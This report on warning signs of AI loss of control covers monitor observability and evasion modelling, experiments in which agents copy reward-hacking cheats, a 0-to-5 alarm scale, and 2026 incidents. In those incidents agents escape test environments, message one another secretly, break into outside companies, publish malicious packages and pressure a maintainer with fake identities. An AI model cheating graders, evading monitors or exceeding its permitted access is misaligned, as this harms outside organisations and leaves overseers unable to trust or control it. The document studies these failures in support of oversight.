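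A figure near 50% is therefore reasonable for new kinds of misbehaviour, and probably too low for familiar ones. However, OpenAI's test used cases that somebody had already found, so it can't show how many the company never found.

### Where the central path leads

Under the central estimates and with no change in policy, the uncooperative share levels off at about 25%. EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk, a threshold it chose somewhat arbitrarily. It says the equations become less reliable above 10% because they leave out what a large uncooperative pool might do to its opponents and how alarmed people might respond. The result is therefore better evidence that the share would pass 10% than that it would level off at 25%.

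In the model, the share gets so high because observability falls as the uncooperative pool grows. Evasion increases, and the shrinking cooperative pool does less monitoring. If observability stayed at 50%, the share would settle at about 16%. By the time the share reaches 25%, however, monitors catch only about a third of misbehaviour, and fixes cover less than a fifth.

AI labour equals human labour after 2.3 doublings, or about a year. The central path crosses 10% roughly 1.4 years later, when AI does ten times as much work as people. Many other plausible worlds move faster. Among simulated worlds that end above 20%, the fastest quarter pass 20% within about five months of AI labour equalling human labour.

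Nothing special happens at that point in the equations, and the forces that decide the outcome operate before it and long afterwards. Starting with better-behaved AI doesn't help in the long run, because the share drifts to the same level wherever it begins. EleutherAI concludes that people can't just aim to be in good shape when they hand the work over to AI, and will have to keep managing it afterwards.

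Any one of four changes would keep the share below 10%:

| Change | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Less leakage from AI labour | About half the central estimate |
| Weaker self-propagation | Below 0.7 times the cooperative rate |
| More effective monitoring | About three times |
| Faster fixing | About six times |

EleutherAI regards the first two mainly as ways the world might turn out easier than it expects. Developers could invest in the other two, monitoring and faster fixing, and monitoring is the better investment. Tripling monitoring would raise observability to about 70% and give developers more faults to fix. Fixing faults six times faster would raise the share of documented faults that are fixed from 56% to 88%, but it wouldn't address undocumented faults. Even extremely fast fixing would leave the uncooperative share at about 8%.

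EleutherAI suggests that safety work needs roughly three times its present funding. That follows if tripling the funding triples the monitoring, which is far from certain. The case for better monitoring doesn't depend on the exact multiple.

### How well the signal works

Observers can see only the misbehaviour that monitors catch, *O* × *u*. To find out how much this reveals, EleutherAI simulated 900 worlds, drawing values for seven uncertain quantities at random from ranges it considered plausible. In 35% of them, the uncooperative share ended below 10%.

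| Reading | Chance of ending well if observed misbehaviour is at or below today's level | Chance if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | 35% | 35% |
| When AI labour equals human labour | 60% | 29% |
| When AI labour is five times human labour | 79% | 22% |

These percentages depend on the ranges. EleutherAI deliberately included a group of worlds with very high leakage, and a more optimistic researcher could leave them out and get a higher starting figure. The improvement between the two readings is more interesting than the percentages themselves, because it shows the tradeoff between getting a warning early and getting an informative one. The later reading is much more informative, but it comes about 2.3 doublings, or nearly a year, after the first.

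A low reading is stronger evidence than a high one. The table implies that only about one world in five would have a low reading when AI labour equals human labour. A high reading, which would set off an alarm set at today's level, would occur in roughly two-thirds of the worlds that end well and nearly nine-tenths of those that end badly, so its likelihood ratio is only about 1.3.

A high enough observed rate of misbehaviour, such as 20%, can justify an alarm, because the actual rate can't be lower than what monitors have correctly caught. About a third of the simulated worlds are visibly different from every good world by the time AI labour equals human labour. But a low observed rate can't guarantee safety, because for every good path in the sample, there is a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of it forever.

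Some of these pairs don't matter much. A world that settles at 9.9% and one that settles at 10.1% look alike because they *are* alike. The worrying pairs have very different amounts of misbehaviour and very different monitoring:

| | Actual misbehaviour | Observability | Observed misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's central estimate | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Much worse world | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |

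A published rate of 2.5% fits both rows. The trend in the published rate can also mislead. If actual misbehaviour doubled from 5% to 10% while observability fell from 50% to 20%, the observed rate would drop from 2.5% to 2%, and a company could truthfully report an improvement.

Something like this may have happened with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with over 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. If monitors caught half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, the two would have misbehaved about equally often. OpenAI's figures don't show whether the share caught fell that far.

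Apollo Research had a related problem when it tested Astra. The model recognised tests more often, and according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way. A company that publishes a misbehaviour rate should therefore publish an estimate of observability beside it. It could get that estimate by planting known misbehaviour among ordinary tasks and measuring the share its monitors catch, though the estimate will be too high if real misbehaviour is better hidden than the planted examples.

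### Sudden failures leave a hump

In EleutherAI's equations, uncooperative AI has to be operating before it can do the work of hiding itself. If a lot of uncooperative AI appears at once, monitors designed for earlier AI will catch a good deal of it at first.

Suppose AI already does nearly all the work of building AI, and a new system raises the uncooperative share from 5% to 50% almost overnight. Observability is still 50%, so observed misbehaviour jumps from 2.5% to 25%. The new system then starts working on ways to evade the monitors, and less cooperative labour is left to improve them. If the share stays at 50% and the other central estimates hold, observability falls to about 33% after one doubling of AI labour and 26% after two. Observed misbehaviour falls to about 17% and then 13%, so a chart of it would show a hump.

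EleutherAI applied the same reasoning to *AI 2027*, in which Agent-3 doesn't work against its developer but Agent-4 does. It modelled this change as a jump in leakage to 0.9, meaning that nearly everything cooperative AI tried to build would be uncooperative unless fixed. In the model, observed misbehaviour rose to a clear peak on the way to near-total takeover.

For comparison, EleutherAI built a smooth path to the same outcome. Leakage is high from the beginning, nearly 40% of AI labour is already uncooperative, and monitors catch only about 7% of the misbehaviour. The observed rate starts at today's 2.5% and never shows an obvious peak, because evasion keeps pace with the growing problem. EleutherAI considers such low observability implausible today and offers the path only as an illustration. Still, it shows that the absence of a peak is evidence only against a sudden failure.

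The hump also depends on two assumptions that a capable schemer might break. A new system could learn during training to hide its misbehaviour, and so evade detection from the start. It could also behave well on nearly every task and misbehave only where it mattered, as Agent-4 does. EleutherAI treats Agent-4 as almost entirely uncooperative, but monitors that count bad tasks might record only a slight rise. In the story, people get suspicious because of what the misbehaviour is about, not how much of it there is.

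In the model, recovery is hard once leakage is that high. With leakage at 0.9, monitoring and fixing would both have to become about 30 times more effective just to hold the uncooperative share slightly above 10%. EleutherAI finds this roughly consistent with the drastic slowdown in the story's happier ending, although it had to guess several of the numbers from the story's prose.

### Agents that learn to cheat from one another

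These results depend heavily on three assumptions, each of which EleutherAI acknowledges is crude: leakage stays constant, all misbehaviour is self-propagating, and uncooperative labour propagates just as well as cooperative labour. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a plain-language guide to the equations, describes the point at which misbehaviour stops needing human help as the most important thing to understand.

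*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), published in November 2026, provides some evidence on all three. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

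Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a file showing their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

The results are hard to reconcile with constant leakage. In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. One harmless-looking sentence was associated with a sevenfold difference in cheating, while EleutherAI's central path becomes safe if leakage falls by half.

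Group size may also matter. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction can strengthen or overturn the preferences of individual models, and that these effects don't grow in proportion to group size. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* similarly concludes that agents that are safe individually often don't form a safe group. In Vaid's experiments, however, size alone had very little effect. With nothing in the shared file, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. What the agents could see had a much larger effect, which a constant leakage rate would not capture.

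These experiments give some support to EleutherAI's assumption that all misbehaviour is self-propagating. The cheats spread although nobody designed them to. Agents copied a cheat about as often whether or not the cheater sent a message recommending it, so ordinary misbehaviour can evidently spread by example.

But the cheating didn't spread very far. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, with nothing to copy, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. EleutherAI's equations concern misbehaviour that passes from one generation of AI to the next, whereas the weights of Vaid's agents never changed. If accepted cheats ended up in training data, the cheating might last longer, but the experiment didn't show that. EleutherAI's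 result depends heavily on how much misbehaviour is self-propagating. If only a tenth of today's misbehaviour is, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5% instead of 25%.

Equal propagation looks doubtful, because bad behavior can spread either better or worse than good behavior. Cheating had an advantage over honest work in these experiments because it was the only way to pass. Watching six honest teammates fail was enough to raise cheating from zero to 14%. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that spread when agents persuade one another, and found that harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. A short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune. The paper calls the risk "real but currently limited". A shortcut that helps agents finish their work may therefore spread much better than an openly hostile idea, and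 a single value of *r* can't describe both.

It also varies between AI systems. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

The experiments also raise a problem with how the equations treat fixing. The equations count uncooperative work as gone once a filter discards it, but that work can still influence other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but they stayed in the shared file, and 34% of the agents who saw them cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents worked better, provided they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

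Propagation that depends this much on circumstances is more dangerous than steady propagation with the same average. A brief period in which misbehaviour spreads easily can do lasting damage that a quiet period doesn't undo. When EleutherAI let leakage and self-propagation fluctuate, the share of worlds that ended well fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on how strong the fluctuations were.

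Vaid's largest experiment suggests measuring whether misbehaviour clusters, as well as its overall rate. It used 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each network, and every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Misbehaviour that propagates should cluster around earlier cases, whereas misbehaviour that comes only from leakage should be scattered more or less at random. In EleutherAI's central estimates, leakage alone never takes the uncooperative share much beyond 5%, so clustering would be a reason to worry even if the overall rate hadn't changed. Investigators would still have to rule out a shared cause. In Vaid's networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rules.

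## Alarm levels and the incidents of 2026

In EleutherAI's simulations, an alarm set at today's rate of misbehaviour went off in roughly two-thirds of the worlds that ended well. Such an alarm might still be worth having, depending on how people respond to it and how burdensome that response is. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance how much evidence justifies each response. Governments often use a graded scale for this. Britain's terrorism threat levels, for example, run from low to critical, and security staff use them to decide how careful to be.

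### A scale from 0 to 5

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed a scale of this kind for AI loss of control in February 2026. The level depends mainly on where and how often people have seen seven indicators, including deception and scheming.

| Level | What people have seen |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere, including in research |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
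| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in one system, or indicators that are becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
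| 5, emergency | Controls have broken down, corrections don't work and harm is occurring at scale, or a system has pursued misaligned goals on its own with effects that cascade through critical infrastructure |

The world moves from Level 1 to Level 2 when the behaviour leaves the laboratory, and to Level 3 when isolated incidents start to form a pattern. Ritika Verma, one of the scale's three authors, explained the step to Level 4 in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026). At Level 3 people can still reverse the situation, at least in theory, while at Level 4 they may be starting to lose that ability.

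In the data-centre example, one agent that ignored an order to stop would be an isolated incident, which is Level 2. If agents at several other companies did the same, it would be Level 3. Copies that nobody could remove would be Level 4 or 5, depending on how much harm they did.

An alarm at Level 4 may come too late. Tkeshelashvili and her coauthors warn that systems at that level may already be widely used by then, and that AI may act too fast for people to contain it. Any response that takes months to prepare would have to start at Level 2 or 3, on weaker evidence.

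They took no formal position on which level the world had reached in February 2026. Some of their evidence comes from real use, which rules out Levels 0 and 1, but the definitions leave it unclear which higher level applies. By their count, the coding assistant that deleted a live database showed three indicators at once. It also did measurable harm, and the description of Level 4 includes both. The definition doesn't make clear whether one such case is enough or whether incidents also have to be widespread. It also sets no time limit on indications, so if old incidents count indefinitely, the level can never go down.

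Users of the scale must choose their own response. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) links the response to the type of incident. For incidents that people can still manage, he says that accidental loss of control should trip an automatic circuit breaker, while adversarial loss of control calls for measures that escalate step by step. Responders would then have to work out quickly which kind they were facing.

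### Alarms set on capabilities

A capability threshold is an ability that a developer names in advance, along with the safeguards it promises to add once a model has that ability. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls these abilities tripwire capabilities and traces the first major discussion of them to late 2023. It gives the example of being able to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

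Unlike the levels, a capability threshold can trigger an alarm before any model has misbehaved, and it comes with a planned response. But developers will get little warning of an ability as broad as automating AI research if they test only for the full ability. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) therefore proposes watching for the smaller skills a model must have before it can take a more dangerous action. It arranges these skills in zones that lead up to a red line. Developers would report each skill to government AI institutes as soon as they found it, before releasing the model, and the institutes would alert one another.

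An AI that behaves well only when testers are watching, for instance, must be able to tell when they are watching. A model without that skill could not follow this pathway. This is the kind of indicator Patton wanted in 1959, a step that the enemy *must* take. But a model may hide the skill during tests, and we learn little from finding it, because most current models already have it.

Analysts also can't easily be sure that a skill is necessary. An analyst might reasonably have listed breaking out of a sealed test environment as a precursor to attacking outside companies. In 2026 OpenAI's models did break out before they attacked a company, but Anthropic's models didn't need to because somebody had left the connection open. A capability alarm would have missed the open connection, so people also need to watch what they have connected a model to.

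### When acting is worth the cost

Suppose a response costs *C* and would avert a loss of *L* if harm were really on its way. People who act pay *C* for certain. People who don't act face an expected loss of *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of the harm. Acting is cheaper when

p > C / L

If the response costs 1 and would avert a loss of 50, people should act once the probability rises above 1/50, or 2%.

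The same formula shows how strong a sign has to be. Someone who starts at 0.5% has odds of 1 to 199 and needs odds of 1 to 49 to reach 2%, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 4. The common sign from the earlier example, with a ratio of 2, would raise the estimate to only about 1%. The rare sign, with a ratio of 10, would raise it to nearly 5% and justify the response.

*L* is the loss the response would avert, which may be much less than the whole loss. A response that works half the time averts only 25 on average, so the threshold doubles to 4%. Responses usually work less well the later they come, so the threshold for a given response can rise as a takeover gets closer, until acting would achieve nothing.

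In this example, a false alarm causes a loss of 1, and a missed alarm causes a loss 49 greater than acting would have. At a probability of exactly 2%, 49 out of 50 alarms will be false, but the alarm will still be worth having. A government that dismisses its analysts after three false alarms is behaving as if the threshold for acting were far higher than 2%.

False alarms can do further harm, though. If several of them persuaded half the AI companies to ignore the next one, the response would avert half as much harm. Some responses also do damage themselves, such as switching off agents that a hospital relies on. Missed alarms are a particular problem with takeover because nobody can lower the threshold afterwards and try again.

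The loss from a takeover would be so large that the formula can justify almost any response. If the loss were 100,000 times the cost of responding, people should act whenever the probability of takeover is above 0.001%, and nobody can tell a 0.001% chance from a 0.01% chance. The formula is more useful for choosing between responses. With a loss of 50, reading an agent's logs at a cost of 0.05 is justified when the probability is above 0.1%, while stopping every agent in the company at a cost of 10 is justified only above 20%. Low-cost measures should therefore start early, before the evidence is strong enough to justify high-cost ones. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. By this formula, a 5% chance would justify any response that costs less than a twentieth of the loss it averts.

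### The break-ins

The incidents of 2026 gave people something to try these alarms on. To compare them, it helps to have a short escape pathway:

1. Agents leave the environment that people meant to confine them to.
2. They get into computers that belong to somebody else.
3. They hide what they are doing.
4. They keep going after people try to stop them.
5. They gain a hold on systems that society can't do without, and nobody can remove them.

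The largest incident began at OpenAI, which was training and testing new models under reduced safeguards. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a detailed timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet |
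| Late May | An OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 4–8 July | The agents overload the store, staff rebuild it, and the agents start a new message board there |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert goes off |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

The alert came 68 days after the first note. One team had seen a sign about six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know that the agents had been talking to one another or why that mattered. They fixed what looked like an ordinary security problem and restarted the tests. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and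 that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly.

OpenAI traced the behaviour to four causes: cheating to earn rewards, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they continued because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

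Anthropic then searched its own records, and in July its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. In all four incidents, the instructions told Claude to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target and said that it had no internet access, but the connection was open by mistake.

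Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise, and carried on. An internal research model, by contrast, stopped when it realised that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. It used a password or similar credential from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the task in any of the four incidents.

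In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported 17 actions that its testers had not sanctioned, 15 by a Mythos 5 agent and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who saw through the attempt and refused. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the testers called it the first time that risks from autonomy and deception had appeared clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

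In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport cites an announcement in which Meta admitted that an agent had accessed servers without permission through a flaw in another company's service. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, also during tests. Both companies' models therefore completed the second step, but these facts alone don't show whether the models hid anything or why they broke in.

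| Incident | Left confinement | Entered others' computers | Hid what they were doing | Kept going when people tried to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, by breaking through controls | Yes | They used secret channels but made little effort to cover their tracks | They came back after one repair, but not after OpenAI stopped the tests |
| Anthropic | Yes, through an open connection | Yes | No sign of it | Nobody tried, because nobody noticed at the time |
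| UK AI Security Institute | No, testers had allowed internet access | They tried to plant code, and a person refused it | Yes, from an outsider | No sign of it |

No agent came near the fifth step. The empty test in Anthropic's row is less reassuring than it may look, because nobody tried to stop Anthropic's agents during the 10 to 34 hours they worked.

### Misconfigured tests or warnings

In July Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its task.) There is a good case for this. The models were instructed to attack something and told that nothing they could reach was real. The Institute for Security and Technology also found that three shared conditions made the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK incidents possible: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real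 time, and the models had some route to the internet. Anthropic later found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind about the models. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the history, were much more likely to say that the evidence came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had reasoned its way to the answer that let it continue. Anthropic also said that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed, based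 only on what Claude said it believed.

Both readings are partly right because they explain different steps. The open connection explains how the models got out, but a harmless agent would have been outside too, so that step is almost no evidence about the models themselves. The connection doesn't explain why Mythos 5 kept going after noting early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the UK case involved no misconfiguration, and OpenAI's agents had to defeat the controls that confined them. OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot".

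The fact that the research model stopped its attack is weaker evidence of safety than it first seemed, because the model continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns of the incident. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how well this result carries over to real systems.

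The most worrying result for anyone designing alarms is that a new Anthropic monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the incident involving Mythos 5 when tested. The monitor, like the model, accepted the argument that everything was simulated. It would have caught the other main incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the Mythos 5 behaviour.

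In August the Institute for Security and Technology placed the incidents at Level 2 because they had moved beyond the test environment and all pointed to unauthorised resource acquisition. Yet it also counted three simultaneous indicators in the UK case, which its definitions list under Level 4. A government relying on the definitions alone could therefore place the case on either side of the point where events become irreversible. The level is clearer if we ask, as Verma does, whether the events were reversible. People stopped the agents and began repairing the damage, so the incidents belong below Level 4.

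### Incidents in ordinary use

All these break-ins happened in tests. The Loss of Control Observatory tries to learn what agents do when ordinary people use them by studying conversations that users share in public. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Observatory, and *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how it works.

They collected posts on X that mentioned AI together with a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap AI model removed the clearly irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the rest out of 9, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. To be kept, a post needed a score of at least 5, which meant that it showed clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour and that ordinary explanations fit less well. They then merged reports of the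 same event and removed those they identified as experiments.

| Stage, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, only one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the one that scored 8, a volunteer rejected an agent's proposed change to a widely used programming library, and the agent then wrote and published a blog post shaming him. Its owner later shared its instructions, which weren't designed to trigger such behaviour. On the escape pathway, the incidents are mostly small examples of the third step or of behaviour that comes before the first, such as ignoring an instruction or lying to a user. Shaffer Shane and his coauthors found no catastrophic case.

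To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 with their consensus. This shows that the model rates posts much as experts do, but the check didn't test whether the screenshots are genuine or whether users explained the context fairly.

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming doesn't explain the whole increase. But neither figure measures how many people were using agents. If the number of users had tripled, incidents per user would have risen only about 1.6-fold.

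Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported that the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, nearly double the number in June. It had already recorded 319 in the month to 12 March. If the method stayed the same, the monthly count fell by about half between March and June, then returned to roughly its March level in July.

Read literally, the Observatory's results fit Level 3 better than Level 2, because they show many incidents in real use, similar behaviour across different products, and a rising count over the five months. The count includes only incidents that somebody noticed and posted, so it would miss the cases where an alarm matters most, those in which an AI successfully deceives its user.

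### Scoring a near miss

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Globaia quotes her and also reports her worry that a later group of agents could cover its tracks, so people might not get such a clear warning again. She was judging how far the incident had gone towards a takeover, which is different from the probability of one. Agents could complete half the steps of a pathway and still have almost no chance of completing the rest, if those were much harder.

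The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that chance for reactors. Its accident sequence precursor programme has reviewed mishaps at American nuclear plants since 1979. For each one, analysts take a mathematical model of the plant, mark whatever failed as failed, and calculate the probability that the remaining safety systems would also have failed and the reactor core would have been damaged. A mishap counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

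In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, down to a thin inner lining. The lining held, the core was undamaged and nobody was hurt, but analysts put the chance of core damage at about six in a thousand, which made the incident a significant precursor.

The same calculation for the Hugging Face incident would take the first two steps as given and estimate the rest. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

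| Remaining step, if the earlier ones happen | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents outlast OpenAI's attempts to stop them | 0.5% | 5% | 30% |
| Everyone else also fails to remove them | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| They gain decisive power that people can't take back | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| All three | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 5,000 | 3 in 100 |

By the nuclear standard, the low guess would be too small to count as a precursor, and the high guess would be 30 times the threshold for a significant one. A reasonable person could defend any of these columns, so for now the score depends mostly on the opinion of whoever calculates it.

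Nuclear analysts can do better because they have records of how often pumps, valves and emergency generators fail. Plants test this equipment regularly, and their operators must report mishaps. An AI model, unlike a pump, might behave differently because somebody is testing it. Developers also replace their models every few months, so failure rates go out of date before anyone has collected much data. And the remaining safeguards may fail together, as when Mythos 5's reasoning misled both the model and the monitor meant to check it.

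The incident records are thin as well. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January, but the company found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It had started looking for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Such logs would at least show how often agents got past one safeguard and how often the next one stopped them. Those frequencies would replace the guesses in the first row or two of the table. The last row would remain a guess, because it depends on how a whole society would cope.

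### Who has to act

At present, the developer is usually the first to know about an incident and the only one able to stop its agents, so the law focuses on requiring developers to report incidents. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) list California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI among several recent legal frameworks that deal with loss of control.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. They have 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of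 catastrophe. Under these definitions, Anthropic probably did not have to report its four incidents, since it found no injuries or concealment.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harm. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think an emergency response may need the information within hours or even minutes.

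Shorter reporting deadlines wouldn't have helped much in 2026, because a deadline starts only when the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI went public two days after its alert, but the alert came eight days after the break-in, so better monitoring would have saved more time than faster reporting. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control still hasn't kept pace with what AI can do.

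It is also unclear what a government should do once it receives a report. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They recommended that developers write and practise escalation plans, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. A year later, the official American response to the Hugging Face incident included a congressional request for a briefing and an instruction from state attorneys general to preserve records, both made after OpenAI had stopped the incident.

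Agents can also cross borders. Axios reported that the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. In the Hugging Face case, five days passed between the company's announcement and OpenAI's admission that its models were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might have spent those five days wondering whether the United States was attacking them. A quick message through the channel could prevent that confusion, but only if the American side already knew whose agents they were.

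OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training runs as part of its response to the break-in. Developers can also act without waiting for an incident. Anthropic's Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. This fits the formula for acting, which depends on the probability of harm and doesn't require an incident.

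The formula also includes how much loss a response averts. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, so most of the delay's value would have to come from the safety work done during it. No particular sign triggered the delay, so outsiders can't tell what would lead Anthropic to delay again, or for how long. If Anthropic published what evidence would make it stop, outsiders could check its decisions against its own standards.

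## Testing a pathway against events

People can check the earlier parts of a pathway before a takeover happens. To see whether the first step has occurred in the data-centre example, the company could count how many of last month's changes its agents made. Repeating the count for a few more months would show whether the agents' share is growing as fast as the pathway assumes. If a pathway comes with equations, researchers can also check whether they explain existing data.

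*AI 2027* has probably had more of this checking than any other takeover story, because it contains so many dates and numbers.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026 Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo went back over the predictions they had made for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes their method in four steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete account of how the future will go.
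2. Wait a while.
3. Check whether events are roughly on track or going somewhere else entirely. If they are on track, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the story.
4. Make the forecast for the rest of the story faster or slower to match.

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the quantities they had predicted were moving at roughly 65% of the story's pace, and that most of their other predictions were on pace. The fourth step is to divide the story's timeline by that rate. In the story, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the same leap would run from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. They also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moved the leap to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

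Individual predictions did much better or worse than 65%:

| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

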